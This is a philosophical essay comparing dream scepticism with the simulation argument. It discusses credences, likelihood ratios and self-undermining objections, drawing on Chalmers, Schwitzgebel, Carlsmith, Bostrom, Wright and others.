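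Schwitzgebel makes the same distinction in *1% Skepticism*. He accepts that cups and houses could exist in a simulation, but says that a simulation must be small or unstable to be as sceptical a scenario as dreaming. For example, it might be about to shut down, or its laws might be about to change.

Dreams may be a useful model for designed worlds, because small simulations resemble them. A person in a ten-minute simulation has a false past and little or no future, and there may be nothing outside the room they are in. A dreamer's situation is similar, except that the dreamer also has a real past and will probably wake up.

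Chalmers and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether small simulations would work. Chalmers says that a world with a few simple laws is simpler than a single city with fake news and false memories of elsewhere. Schwitzgebel replies that simplicity of laws is only one kind of simplicity, since a planet contains far more objects and people than a city. He adds that simulating a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk would require little fakery. If some of them looked up sports results on their phones, the simulators could easily fake those for a few minutes.

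In his reply, Chalmers accepts that such "tiny" simulations are possible, but he thinks it is hard to find a stable size between one room and most of the Earth. Something has to produce the calls and memories from outside a simulated New York, and convincing callers would have to be almost fully simulated people, who would mention other people in turn. The argument is strong if the city's inhabitants remember things well and think clearly, but weaker if the simulators can interfere with their minds.

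Schwitzgebel, like Bostrom, thinks that simulators could rewrite the memories of people who noticed faults. Chalmers calls this mind control and sets it aside as a separate sceptical problem, because someone could do it to us without any simulation. Mind control and simulation are separate, as he says, but dreams combine them. A dreaming brain produces a small, badly maintained world and also makes the dreamer less likely to notice its faults. Simulators who built a world using little computation and hid its faults through mind control would be doing the same.

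A small simulation without mind control would be like a dream in size but not in how its inhabitants think. Chalmers mentions the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, in which only California is simulated and a driver heading for Nevada finds the road closed for repair. A clear-headed driver might investigate the closure, while someone dreaming the same trip might turn around and forget about Nevada.

The tiny simulations that Chalmers thinks would be easiest to build closely resemble dreams. Their inhabitant might just be waking up, with few specific memories and only a vague sense of having a life and a world outside the room. Chalmers finds it unclear why anyone would want to make such a simulation. Brains produce similar experiences without anyone deciding to make them, which is one reason dreams are common, whether or not tiny simulations ever will be.

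### A lifelong dream as a large simulation

A dream could also resemble a simulation. Suppose someone has dreamt an orderly life from birth, with reliable laws, lasting objects and friends who remember yesterday's conversation. The part of their mind that produces the dream would have to keep track of all this, as simulators do with their database. If the dream stayed as regular as our own experience for forty years, it would have more in common with an ancestor simulation than with ordinary dreams.

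A lifelong dream might lack other conscious people. Simulating a person in the way Bostrom describes takes about as much computation as a brain performs, so a human brain couldn't simulate even one other person while also doing the dreamer's own thinking. But a lifelong dreamer couldn't use this to show that they were awake, because everything they knew about the size of brains would come from the dream. The mind having the dream might be far larger than a human one. Such a mind would be very like a computer running a simulation, except that nobody would have designed the world, and the mind running it would also be one of its inhabitants.

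The table compares the four cases on the five points:

| | Ordinary dream | Small, brief simulation | Lifelong orderly dream | Ancestor simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What produces the world** | The sleeper's brain | Simulators, with a computer | The dreamer's own mind | Simulators, with a computer |
| **Stable laws** | No | Perhaps, while it lasts | Yes, or it seems so | Yes |
| **What continues unobserved** | Probably very little | Perhaps nothing outside the room | Whatever the mind keeps track of | Most things, or records of them |
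| **Other conscious people** | Probably none | A few, or none | None, unless the mind is vast | Billions, if computation is enough |
| **A self outside** | Yes, asleep in bed | Not necessarily | Yes, but one that has never been awake | No |

Dreams are the better model for how easily a mind can accept the world it is given. They show that people can feel present in a place that isn't there, believe in a past that never happened and overlook obvious faults. A designer could exploit these weaknesses, but we know about them from dreams. Dreams are also the better model for moments when experience is confused or has no clear beginning, such as the first seconds after waking in an unfamiliar room.

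A large simulation is the better model for the features of waking life that dreams reproduce badly or not at all. These include decades of connected events, laws that hold up when scientists test them, and friends who have been thinking about something else since we last saw them. A lifelong dream could match the first two, but it would have to be so much like a large simulation that we could no longer learn much about it from ordinary dreams.

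## How resemblance changes the probabilities

The estimate that one conscious moment in eleven belongs to a dream gives a dream of flying the same weight as a dream of reading in a chair. To judge whether they are dreaming, someone who seems to be reading in a chair also needs to know how often dreams resemble that experience.

### Multiplying numbers by likeness

Suppose a life contains $D$ dreaming moments and $W$ waking ones. A share $p_D$ of the dreaming moments and a share $p_W$ of the waking ones are like the reader's present moment, in which they seem to see a steady page in a room they remember entering. The life then contains $D \times p_D$ dreaming moments of this kind and $W \times p_W$ waking ones, so the odds that the reader is dreaming are

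$$\frac{D}{W} \times \frac{p_D}{p_W}.$$

The second fraction is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an experience on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. On Westerhoff's figures, $D/W$ is 1/10. If experiences like the reader's are a hundred times rarer among dreaming moments than among waking ones, the likelihood ratio is 1/100 and the odds of dreaming are 1 to 1,000. The reader's credence in dreaming should then be about 0.1%, rather than the 9% that $D/W$ alone would give.

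Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of 1/100, and it matters more than $D/W$ does. Including dreams from non-REM sleep might raise $D/W$ from 1/10 to about 1/3, which would roughly triple the odds of dreaming, but the likelihood ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio is also hard to estimate by combining separate signs, because the signs may not be independent. A dream stable enough to contain a readable page is probably more likely than most to contain a memory of walking into the room. So if each sign favours being awake by 20 to 1, the two together may favour it by much less than 400 to 1.

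The same formula works for simulation if we replace $D/W$ with the number of simulated people per unsimulated person. The table uses a hypothetical ratio of 1,000.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds of dreaming | Credence in dreaming | Odds of being simulated | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1/100 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
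| 1/10,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |

With 1,000 simulated people per unsimulated person, a person is more likely to be unsimulated only if the likelihood ratio is below 1/1,000. A ratio of 1/100 makes dreaming a remote possibility but still leaves a person ten times more likely to be simulated than unsimulated. But the last two columns depend on there being that many simulated people. Someone who has a credence of one third that there are, and otherwise expects none, should have a credence of at most about one third in being simulated.

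Simulators who want to study their own past can keep the likelihood ratio near 1 by comparing the simulation with their records and correcting it where the two differ. Running a good simulation a million times doesn't make it less like the original. Dreams aren't designed to match waking life. They draw on memories of it, so a dreamed kitchen looks like a kitchen, but if the words on a page change, nothing corrects the error and the dreamer seldom notices.

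However, not every designer will try to make simulated lives resemble ours. If only one simulated life in a thousand were as ordinary as ours and the rest were adventure stories, the likelihood ratio would be about 1/1,000. A large enough number of simulations could still offset the low ratio.

### Schwitzgebel's one in a thousand

Schwitzgebel's credence of about 0.1% in dreaming matches the worked example, but he reaches it differently. He favours the view that dreams are sketchy, more like lying in bed and thinking about the office than like sitting in it. If that is right, the clutter on his desk and the hum of the freeway outside are strong evidence that he is awake. But Schwitzgebel knows that Revonsuo, Windt and other researchers think dreams can be highly realistic, so he allows a 20% chance that he is wrong about what dreams are generally like. If he is wrong, he thinks there is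 a 20% chance that he commonly dreams of ordinary office life. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance that he is wrong and commonly has such dreams. Given that 4%, he sees no good way to get his credence in dreaming down to 0.001%.

The odds formula shows why. Suppose he either never has such dreams or has them commonly, in which case they take up as large a share of his dreaming as office life does of his waking. The likelihood ratio is then 0.04. With ten waking moments for every dreaming one, the odds that he is dreaming are 1 to 250, a probability of about 0.4%. If the dreams take up only a tenth of that share, the probability is 0.04%. Both figures are within the factor of ten that he allows himself.

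His remaining doubt therefore comes mostly from ignorance about dreams. Better dream research might remove it, but another look around the office wouldn't, because if his dreams copy office life, they probably copy looking around the office too.

He also considers philosophical arguments that he can be certain he is awake. Perhaps a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, or only a waking person can succeed in referring to themselves as "I". But he isn't sure that any of these theories is true, so they can't make him sure that he is awake.

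Even a very small credence can affect what a person does. While walking across an empty campus after reading about false awakenings, Schwitzgebel put his credence that he was dreaming at around 0.3% and jumped to see whether he could fly. Flying would have been wonderful, and he lost almost nothing by failing.

Schwitzgebel also gives a credence of about 0.1%, within a factor of ten, to living in a small or unstable simulation. For this to be true, the universe must contain many simulated people, he must be one of them, and his simulation must be small or unstable. He doesn't put a number on each step, but 10% for each would give 0.1%. His estimate covers only the kinds of simulation that would make most of his beliefs false, not simulation in general.

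The two figures of 0.1% come from different doubts. He knows that dreams exist but doubts that they are much like his present experience. He doubts that small simulations exist at all, but if they do, a designer could make them as much like his office as they wanted.

### Winning the lottery

Some experiences are more common in dreams than in waking life, so having one makes it more likely that you are dreaming. Turchin and colleagues propose this as a general rule for unlikely events, and give the example of winning a million dollars in a lottery.

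If 100 people in a city win a million dollars at some point in their lives, and a million people each have one ten-minute dream of winning, dreamed wins outnumber real ones by 10,000 to 1. Someone who has just heard that they have won, and has no other evidence, should be almost certain that they are dreaming. Even if the rest of their experience favours being awake by 100 to 1, the odds are still 100 to 1 that they are dreaming.

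A week later, the odds have reversed. On the eighth day, the real winners are awake for sixteen hours each, a total of 1,600 hours, while nearly all the dreamers woke up long ago. The only dreams that still matter are those in which the dreamer seems to remember an orderly week of bank appointments, tax forms and calls from relatives. If one dreamed win in 100,000 is like this, there are ten such dreams, lasting 100 minutes in total. The odds are now 960 to 1 in favour of being awake.

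The proposal applies to the moment of surprise but not to the life that follows. Turchin and colleagues extend it to deaths, wars and accidents, because such events are far more common in dreams than in most lives. But grief may last years, while a dream of bereavement lasts minutes.

Some situations leave no time to wait for consequences. Schwitzgebel imagines an innocent prisoner strapped to a chair as the executioner approaches, and suggests that people dream of this far more often than they live through it. The prisoner might try imagining the executioner turning into a dog, since that could work in a dream. But Schwitzgebel says the prisoner shouldn't give up any real chance of escape to try it.

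People in a faithful ancestor simulation win the lottery as often as they did in the original history, so a win is no evidence of being in one, and a week of orderly consequences is no evidence against it. A win would be evidence for a simulation whose makers liked exciting lives. Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that a dull life could also be simulated, as part of a whole world that somebody built for the sake of its more interesting inhabitants. Dullness is therefore stronger evidence against being in a simulation of only a few people than against being in one of a whole world.

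### Squid people and missing books

Simulations may also contain minds whose experiences are quite unlike mine, but these can't raise my chance of being simulated, however many there are. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, imagines a person whose trustworthy government announces that it will never simulate humans but will run a billion simulations of squid people with tentacle arms. The squid people will believe, as this person does, that their civilisation is at an early stage. But the person can see that they have hands, so they know they are not one of the squid people. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is therefore zero, and the odds of being a squid person remain zero even with a billion simulations.

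The same applies to dreams. A reader may spend much of the night dreaming of being chased or missing trains, but those dreams don't affect the probability that this quiet moment with a book is a dream. This is another reason not to compare all dreams with all simulated people.

Minds unlike ours don't count as evidence in the opposite direction either. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* describe an argument that ants can't be conscious, because if they were, most conscious beings would be ants or simpler creatures, and we should expect to be one of them. The argument assumes we should expect to be typical of all conscious beings. Chalmers doubts that assumption and says the simulation argument doesn't depend on it, because it compares only beings with experiences like ours.

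But the reasoning we used to dismiss the squid people also seems to let us dismiss ancestor simulations. In another of Carlsmith's cases, the government promises to run a billion simulations of its own history but admits that many details will be lost. None of the simulated people will have the same books on their shelves as an office worker who hears the announcement. The worker looks at the shelf, sees those books, and concludes, "I am not simulated." If this reasoning works, we can all use it to reach the same conclusion, because nobody expects simulators to reproduce every shelf exactly.

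Philosophers have raised this as an objection to Bostrom. He relies on scientific claims about how much computing power advanced civilisations will have, but has to set aside claims that seem just as well supported, such as that the stars we see are real. Jonathan Birch calls this selective scepticism. The office worker would be doing the same by believing the announcement about the billion simulations and disregarding the one about the books.

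Carlsmith thinks that the objection has some force against Bostrom's way of arguing, but that looking at the shelf is a bad way to show that one is unsimulated. He imagines a scientist in a white room who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like hers. She should feel uneasy about assuming that she is the original. Suppose a small fault stops the scanner from copying the random specks of light in her visual field. It would be strange if this reassured her completely, and stranger still if she then lost all her confidence after reading a student's note that the scanner had been fixed.

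He therefore repairs the argument by asking what someone should have expected before looking at the shelf. The office worker's books could be on the unsimulated planet or on any of the billion simulated ones, and nothing about the books makes one of these planets more likely than another. Finding the books on the shelf doesn't make the unsimulated planet any more probable. The office worker was confident only because they had assumed from the start that the books were on the unsimulated planet and had never considered the other possibilities.

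The repaired argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's estimates of computing power. Its only claim is that a person can't give much credence to the possibility that they are unsimulated but nearly everyone else who seems to live early in their civilisation's history is simulated. If someone gives 20% credence to there being 999,999 simulated people of this kind for every unsimulated one, their credence that this is true and that they are unsimulated can be at most one in five million. They could accept a credence of nearly 20% in being simulated, or lower the 20%. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how they should adjust their credences, but he thinks it would be dogmatic to cut the 20% to almost nothing just to avoid concluding that they might be simulated.

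His repair shows which differences matter. The particular titles on a shelf are as improbable in a simulation as outside one, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. Similarly, a reader can't show that they are awake by arguing that no dream has ever contained this exact paragraph, because the exact paragraph is very unlikely in waking life too. But dreams also differ from waking life in systematic ways. Reading of any kind, for example, is much rarer in dreams, and that difference doesn't cancel. Ancestor simulations may differ from the original mostly in accidental ways, like the titles on a shelf.

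It is less clear whether the difference between people and squid people is accidental. Carlsmith's best guess is that it is, and that his repaired argument applies there too. The listener is certainly not a squid person, but lion people might be simulating them as a human who hears a false announcement about simulating squid people. If humans are no more likely to be the simulators than the simulated, the listener can't be confident in the government's story. On this view, the listener's chance of being simulated rises because they take seriously the general idea that some creatures simulate huge numbers of others, not because of the squid people themselves.

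Carlsmith thinks the cases of the specks, the books and the squid people probably all succeed or all fail. But the squid case seems weaker, because it depends on how likely lion people are to simulate humans, and we know nothing about that. We can see why a simulation of an office would have some books in it. People have reported thousands of dreams, so we don't have to guess what sort of experience dreams usually contain.

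### Should credence follow the count?

All these calculations rely on some form of the indifference principle, Bostrom's rule for turning a count into a credence. In 2003, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objected to Bostrom's use of it. As Chalmers explains in the appendices, the objection depends on the idea that seeing something provides more evidence than only seeming to see it. Ichikawa applies the same idea to dreams. If the idea is right, an unsimulated person who sees a wooden desk has evidence that a simulated person lacks, and needn't treat being simulated and being unsimulated as equally likely.

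Chalmers answers with simpler cases. In one, a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have unknowingly taken a drug and are hallucinating a normal scene. You seem to see a cat. Even if you did not take the drug, you should be only 50% confident that there is a cat. In another, nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms. A visitor who knows this should be 90% confident that the zebra in front of them is a hologram, even if it is real. Chalmers concludes that simulated and unsimulated people should reason in the same way if they know that most people like them are simulated.

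This seems right, and it answers well anyone who hopes to escape the simulation argument just by looking at a desk. But the person with the cat has learned from an authority how many people are hallucinating, and we have no such source for how many people are simulated. Weatherson's objection fails only to the extent that we have good reason to believe the claimed number of simulated people.

Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil tests the principle in a case where the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth by pressing a button. In Chalmers's retelling, the Philosophy Defense Force creates ten duplicates of him with exactly the same experiences, and tells him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. According to Elga, Dr Evil should think he is ten times more likely to be a duplicate than the original, and so should not press it. Many philosophers disagree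 and think that the original has reason to believe he is the original.

Chalmers treats the even split only as a default. He discusses one possible reason to override it, which is that people know they are not the simulated people they themselves create. If I press a red button and create a trillion people who remember pressing a green one, I know that I'm not one of them. But he notes that an unsimulated person with a green button might have created a trillion people with red ones. Carlsmith reasons in much the same way about the squid people.

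Much of this dispute does not arise for dreams. Philosophers can disagree about whether the original Dr Evil may reasonably insist that he is not a copy. But a person's dreaming and waking moments all belong to that person, so the question is which part of their life they are in, not which person they are. Someone who sides with the original Dr Evil therefore has no similar reason to object to counting dreams when estimating the probability that they are dreaming.

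### Would most simulations be a mess?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the even division. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, he gives two reasons for being moderately confident that he is not simulated. One is that simulation was improbable to begin with. He can't rule out that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that angels who never interact with ordinary matter fill the café where he is sitting, but he gives these possibilities negligible credence. He treats an unseen layer of reality beneath our own the same way, and admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes in the simulation.

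Schwarz's other reason concerns the likelihood ratio. He thinks that most of the computer programs that could generate a person's experiences would produce something poorer, more fragmented and more chaotic than what we have, so our rich and orderly experience is evidence that we are not simulated. To the objection that simulators would want to produce orderly experiences, he responds by asking how we know what they want, or that there are any simulators, since the computer might have formed by chance.

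The experiences Schwarz expects from most programs sound a lot like dreams. His expectation is reasonable if nobody designs the programs, and a sleeping brain really does produce such experiences. It is a much weaker objection to Bostrom, whose third alternative requires many simulated people to exist because advanced civilisations choose to create people like their ancestors. Anyone considering that possibility is already assuming something about what the simulators want. Schwarz can reply that the assumption is unjustified, but then he is disputing the number of ancestor simulations, not how much they would resemble our lives.

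Dreams also count against Schwarz's view that scenarios in which our experiences deceive us deserve negligible credence from the start. Everyone has been in such a scenario many times. If dreams were just like waking life and took up half our time, it would be unreasonable to be almost certain of being awake. We are confident of being awake mainly because dreams are different, not because it is irrational to take deception seriously. Schwarz could answer that we learned how common dreams are by trusting our waking experience, whereas we have no such evidence about simulations. That is a fair distinction, but it means that the low credence depends on the evidence.

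### A small chance of a great many simulations

Thomas argues that we need to consider only how many simulated people we should expect if we are *not* simulated, because in that case our evidence about computers is evidence about the original world. So he thinks the simulation argument doesn't require good evidence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones, although it seems to.

Suppose that if I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody like me is ever simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 such people per unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is

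$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.$$

Thomas proves that the odds of my being simulated are then at least 10 to 1. We can give a weight of 1 to the possibility that many people are simulated but I am not. The possibility that nobody is simulated gets a weight of 9, because it is nine times as probable if I am unsimulated. If there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated person, I am 100 times as likely to be simulated as not, so the possibility that I am simulated gets a weight of 100. The total weight for my being unsimulated is only 10. This is surprising because the reasoning began with a 90% chance that there were no simulated people.

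Carlsmith, responding to an earlier version of the argument, accepts the arithmetic but disagrees with keeping the 10% fixed. Most people arrive at a figure like that by assuming they are not simulated and then thinking about the future. Once they accept that they would probably be simulated in a world full of simulated people, they can move nearly all of the 10% to being simulated and leave the 90% unchanged. The table shows the result of each approach, ignoring other ways of being simulated.

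| | Keeping the 10% fixed for unsimulated people, as Thomas does | Moving only the 10%, as Carlsmith suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated people | 8.2% | 90% |
| Many simulated people, but I am not one | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Many simulated people, and I am one | 90.9% | 9.9% |

To show why he resists Thomas's conclusion, Carlsmith imagines a world where simulations seem impossibly expensive, everyone has promised never to run any, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Expert forecasters, who assume they are unsimulated, still see a one-in-a-billion chance that people will survive and run a billion billion simulations of this period. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore enormous, so by Thomas's reasoning, everyone should be nearly certain that they are simulated.

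Carlsmith's alternative seems more sensible here, but it also has an uncomfortable consequence. In the table's example, someone who learned for certain that they were unsimulated would have to lower the chance of many future simulations from 10% to about 0.1%, even though they had learned nothing new about anyone's plans or computers. Both ways of adjusting are consistent with the mathematics.

Unlikely hypotheses have much less effect on the odds of dreaming than on the odds of being simulated. If someone gives a 1% chance that dreams contain a hundred times as much experience per second as researchers think, the expected ratio of dreaming to waking experience rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. With a likelihood ratio of 1/100, the odds of dreaming are still only about 1 to 500. Sleep limits how much anyone can dream, but nothing similar limits simulations, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of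 them could dominate the calculation.

Thomas concedes that his argument also depends on which people he counts. If he counts everyone who lives in something like the twenty-first century, there might be many simulated people, but he may have further evidence that he isn't one of them. He seems to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, and simulators would probably save effort by faking most of it. If he counts only people whose universe really is like that, he may find few simulated people. He tentatively replies that we have evidence only of how the universe appears, or that the high expected ratio might stop us from knowing that it is as it seems.

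He also rejects the common idea that discovering a laboratory full of simulated worlds would make us more likely to be simulated. Suppose the original world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of these runs 100 more, which run none. Then 99% of the worlds contain no simulations. Finding simulations in our world could therefore be evidence that we are in the original one.

### The parity objection

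The parity objection to the simulation argument is that if counting doesn't persuade us that we are dreaming, it shouldn't persuade us that we are simulated. This objection fails in its simple form. With one dreaming moment for every ten waking ones and a likelihood ratio of 1/100, the odds of dreaming are 1 to 1,000. With 1,000 simulated people per unsimulated person and a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1. The same rule gives odds that differ by a factor of a million, so we can consistently reject the conclusion that we are dreaming and accept the conclusion that we are simulated.

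Suppose that dreams met both conditions, so that people slept for all but a minute of each day and their dreams were as detailed and orderly as waking life, each continuing from the last. Someone who knew this and still felt sure of being in the waking minute would seem reckless. Real dreams are too few, and too unlike waking life, for counting to lead us to believe that we are dreaming, so our refusal to believe it is no evidence against counting.

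The objection is stronger against anyone who takes the figures for simulation as seriously as the figures for dreams. Researchers have woken thousands of sleepers to find out how often people dream and what their dreams are like. Nobody has observed a simulated person, so both the 1,000 and the likelihood ratio of 1 are suppositions. Even the argument's defenders put the probability that we are simulated well below 99.9%. According to Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom has put it at around 20% and Chalmers at around 25%.

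Carlsmith considers a different kind of parity. Someone who comes to take simulation seriously has accepted that their situation may be very strange. It could then be strange in many other ways, so perhaps they should also become more confident that they are dreaming or that they are a brain in a vat. He finds this intuition plausible but thinks we can give it up, because the simulation argument offers a particular reason to take simulation seriously, which is that most people like us might be simulated. Nothing similar supports the claim that most people like us are brains in vats. Counting dreams does give some reason to suspect that one is dreaming, but it has always supported a doubt of about one in a thousand, and learning about computers doesn't change that.

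The comparison with dreams does hold for small simulations whose makers don't care about accuracy. If such a simulation contained changing pages and confused people, a clear-headed reader could reject the idea that they were in it on the same evidence they use to reject dreaming. They would need to be more careful about the conclusion, though, because the number of simulations could be far larger. Dreaming would still be improbable if people dreamed three times as much, but multiplying the number of careless simulations by a million could outweigh even a likelihood ratio of 1/10,000.

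## Whether evidence from inside a dream or simulation can be trusted

All these calculations start from facts that people learned from experience. They know how often people dream because sleepers wake up and report it, and they estimate what future computers could do from the physics and machines around them. But a dreamer may have dreamt the sleep research, and someone who has always been simulated has seen only simulated machines. If the conclusion that someone is dreaming or simulated is true, it casts doubt on the facts that led to it.

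### Moore and Maitzen on the dream argument

Moore made this charge against the dream argument in his essay "Certainty". He accepted that some of his sensory experiences were like images that had occurred in dreams. *You Are Now Dreaming*, a post on an Emory University blog, points out that anyone who accepts this must be able to know that dreams have occurred. Moore asked how a sceptic could know that and still conclude that nobody knows they are awake. If the sceptic is dreaming, he may be "only dreaming that dreams have occurred".

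Carol White and Thomas Gillespie replied that someone who dreams that dreams have occurred is having a dream, so at least one dream has occurred. Maitzen (2010), in *A Dilemma for Skeptics*, agrees that this defeats Moore's version, but he thinks it shows only that a perfectly lifelike dream is conceivable. Most people accept that they can know something even though they could conceivably be wrong about it, so being able to conceive of such a dream threatens their knowledge no more than being able to conceive of a deceiving demon.

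The sceptic has to say that people actually mistake dreams for waking life if the argument is to pose a real threat. But people discover this mistake after they wake up, and someone who says "I can tell now that it wasn't real" assumes they can tell they are awake. Maitzen concludes that the sceptic must either claim merely that such mistakes are possible or rely on the kind of knowledge that the argument says nobody has.

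He also considers whether experience could reveal its own unreliability. Suppose someone seems to be climbing Mount Everest and a second later is in bed. This looks contradictory only to someone who knows how fast people can travel. Five colleagues may insist that the climber was indoors at a conference all day, but the climber could be dreaming the colleagues.

Maitzen's dilemma works well against a sceptic who says that we know nothing about the world. It works much less well against Schwitzgebel, who thinks that his evidence about dreams leaves him with a small doubt, a credence of about 0.1% that he is dreaming. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism*, draws a distinction much like Maitzen's. He sees no grounds for suspecting that alien neuroscientists put his brain in a vat last night, but he sees some grounds for suspecting that he is dreaming, because serious researchers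 hold theories on which dreams can be just like waking life.

### Wright's maundering argument

Wright (1991), in *Scepticism and Dreaming*, tried to show that the dream argument undermines itself even in its strongest form. This is a demanding standard, because a sceptic who drops the claim that we lack knowledge can still say that our beliefs are unjustified, and one who can't prove the premises can still say that nobody is in a position to reject them. Catching a sceptic in a contradiction isn't enough either, because the argument is a puzzle for anyone who finds its premises plausible, whether or not any sceptics exist.

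Wright frames the argument in terms of warrant. Roughly, a belief is warranted if the person has good enough reason for it and formed it in a way that makes it more likely to be true. If someone believes it is raining because of a vivid dream, the belief isn't warranted, even if it happens to be raining. The argument then runs:

1. Nobody ever has a warrant for believing that they are not dreaming.
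2. By thinking about what dreaming is, anyone can get a warrant for believing that if perception gives them a warrant for something, they are not dreaming.
3. So perception never gives anyone a warrant for anything.

Suppose perception gives someone a warrant for believing there is a fire in front of them. Wright assumes that they can then also get a warrant for believing that they have this warrant. Combined with premise 2, that gives them a warrant for believing they are not dreaming, but premise 1 rules out such a warrant.

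He supports premise 1 with an example about measurement. Measuring a skirting board can't give you better reason to believe it is twelve feet long than you have to believe that you measured it properly. The same goes for a test of whether you are awake, because, as Stroud had argued, you might only have dreamt that you passed it.

Wright then invents a state he calls maundering. It feels just like normal waking life, but a person in it can neither perceive anything nor reason competently. He needs more than ordinary dreams because people may sometimes reason well in them. The idea of maundering makes sense because thoughts can occur in the right order without any understanding. Someone under hypnosis, for example, might confidently recite a proof they cannot follow.

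If we replace dreaming with maundering and perception with reasoning, the same steps lead to the conclusion that reasoning never warrants anything. But the only warrant for premise 2 came from reasoning, so the new argument undermines its own premise. Wright thinks the premises about dreaming have exactly the same kind of support as those about maundering, so that support can't jointly justify either set. He suspects the mistake is assuming that people must earn every warrant. Perhaps we are entitled to accept that we are awake without testing it, an idea he finds in Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*.

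He says he has not shown that he is warranted in thinking he is awake. His critics doubt that he has shown even as much as he does claim. Tymoczko and Vogel (1992), in *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, point out that a sceptic about reason doesn't have to believe the premises. It is enough that people who trust reason believe them, because if those premises lead to a contradiction, reason has discredited itself.

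Tymoczko and Vogel also argue that Wright's rules for warrant produce a contradiction even without dreaming or maundering. Consider the statement "I do not have warrant for this statement". If I had a warrant for it, the rules would give me warrants both for believing that I have one and for believing that I don't, which they forbid. So I have no warrant for it. But then the statement is true, and I have just proved it, which gives me a warrant for it. The fault may therefore lie in the rules rather than in the sceptic's premises.

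They add a shorter dream argument that drops one of the disputed rules, the assumption that having a warrant lets you get a warrant for believing that you have it. If the composer Berlioz was French, then John Major is not *falsely* dreaming that Berlioz was French. So if Major has no warrant for ruling out that he is falsely dreaming it, he has no warrant for believing that Berlioz was French. Pritchard (2001), in a paper also called *Scepticism and Dreaming*, doubts that Wright found a sceptical argument to refute, and thinks Wright's response would be inadequate even if he had.

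Wright's defence would be of limited use against an argument about probability. Even if we are entitled to assume that we are awake, we may not be entitled to be 99.999% sure of it rather than 99.9%.

### Selective scepticism about simulations

Bostrom's argument faces a similar charge. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

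- We have good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computers.
- Our evidence doesn't favour our being unsimulated. For example, it doesn't support the claim that we have real human hands.
- We are in at least as good a position to know about our own bodies as about the limits of computers.

For his estimates, Bostrom needs to assume that we know what computers could do. To use the indifference principle, he also needs our evidence to be neutral about whether we are simulated. He therefore has to deny that we know our bodies are flesh, but it would be odd to lack that knowledge while knowing what a planet-sized computer could do.

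Thomas cites a related objection from Crawford, who argued in 2013 that the simulation argument results in "epistemic instability". Someone who trusts the estimates of computing power concludes that they are simulated, so they stop trusting the estimates. They then have no reason to think they are simulated, so they start trusting the estimates again.

Danila Medvedev objected in 2003 that simulated people can't draw conclusions about reality, and therefore can't prove that they are simulated. Turchin and colleagues reply that he already assumes we are in a simulation. But they admit that his objection casts doubt on our guesses about the simulators' computing power, their ethics and whether they descend from humans.

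Sommers compares a fact learned inside a dream or simulation to a deposit paid on credit. A deposit normally shows that a buyer has some money of their own, but a borrowed one doesn't. Similarly, facts about computers seem to give the simulation argument independent support, but if its conclusion is true, the computers we learned those facts from are part of the simulation. The same comparison applies to someone who cites dream research as a reason to think they are dreaming.

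### Borrowing a belief to cast doubt on it

Nevertheless, a person can legitimately argue from a premise without accepting it. Suppose a guidebook contains a notice that half of its entries are wrong. A reader who trusts the guidebook has to believe the notice, which is a reason to doubt the guidebook, and any other reader doubts it already. The notice may be wrong too, but that is hardly a reason to rely on every other page. Similarly, Sommers can argue that if counting worlds worked, we would probably be dreaming, without having to believe that counting works.

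Maitzen replies to this defence that it is common sense both that we have had convincing dreams and that we can often distinguish waking from dreaming. Someone who starts from common sense can therefore reject the sceptic's claim that the two are indistinguishable. This is a good answer to a sceptic who says we can never tell, but people who can often tell may still be wrong occasionally.

Schwitzgebel replies to Maitzen that a moderate sceptic can accept part of the objection. Once you suspect that you are dreaming, you should trust your memories of dream research a little less, and perhaps adjust your credence that you are dreaming. But you have gained no new reason to think that you are awake, so some doubt remains.

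He gives the example of someone who vividly remembers talking to a demon ten minutes ago. The demon said that she would toss a coin five minutes later. If it landed heads, she would mix false memories with the true ones from the half hour on either side of the toss, which includes the conversation. Trusting the memory gives this person a reason to doubt it, but it would be strange for them to conclude that all their memories of the past half hour must be accurate.

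How much an argument undermines itself depends on how strong its conclusion is. Someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that they are dreaming loses very little even if dreamt evidence is worthless, because by their own estimate they are almost certainly not relying on it. Someone who becomes 99.9% confident that they are simulated must be equally confident that everything they know about computers comes from inside a simulation. The dream argument can therefore withstand the objection if it concludes only that there is a small chance of dreaming, but the simulation argument needs a further defence if it leads to near certainty.

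### Bostrom's reply

In his FAQ, Bostrom argues that his conclusion follows whether or not we are simulated:

- If we are in a simulation, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third alternative is true.
- If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is accurate, and it supports the conclusion that at least one of the three alternatives is true.

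This reply relies on our knowledge of computers only in the case where we are unsimulated, so it doesn't require simulated people to trust theirs.

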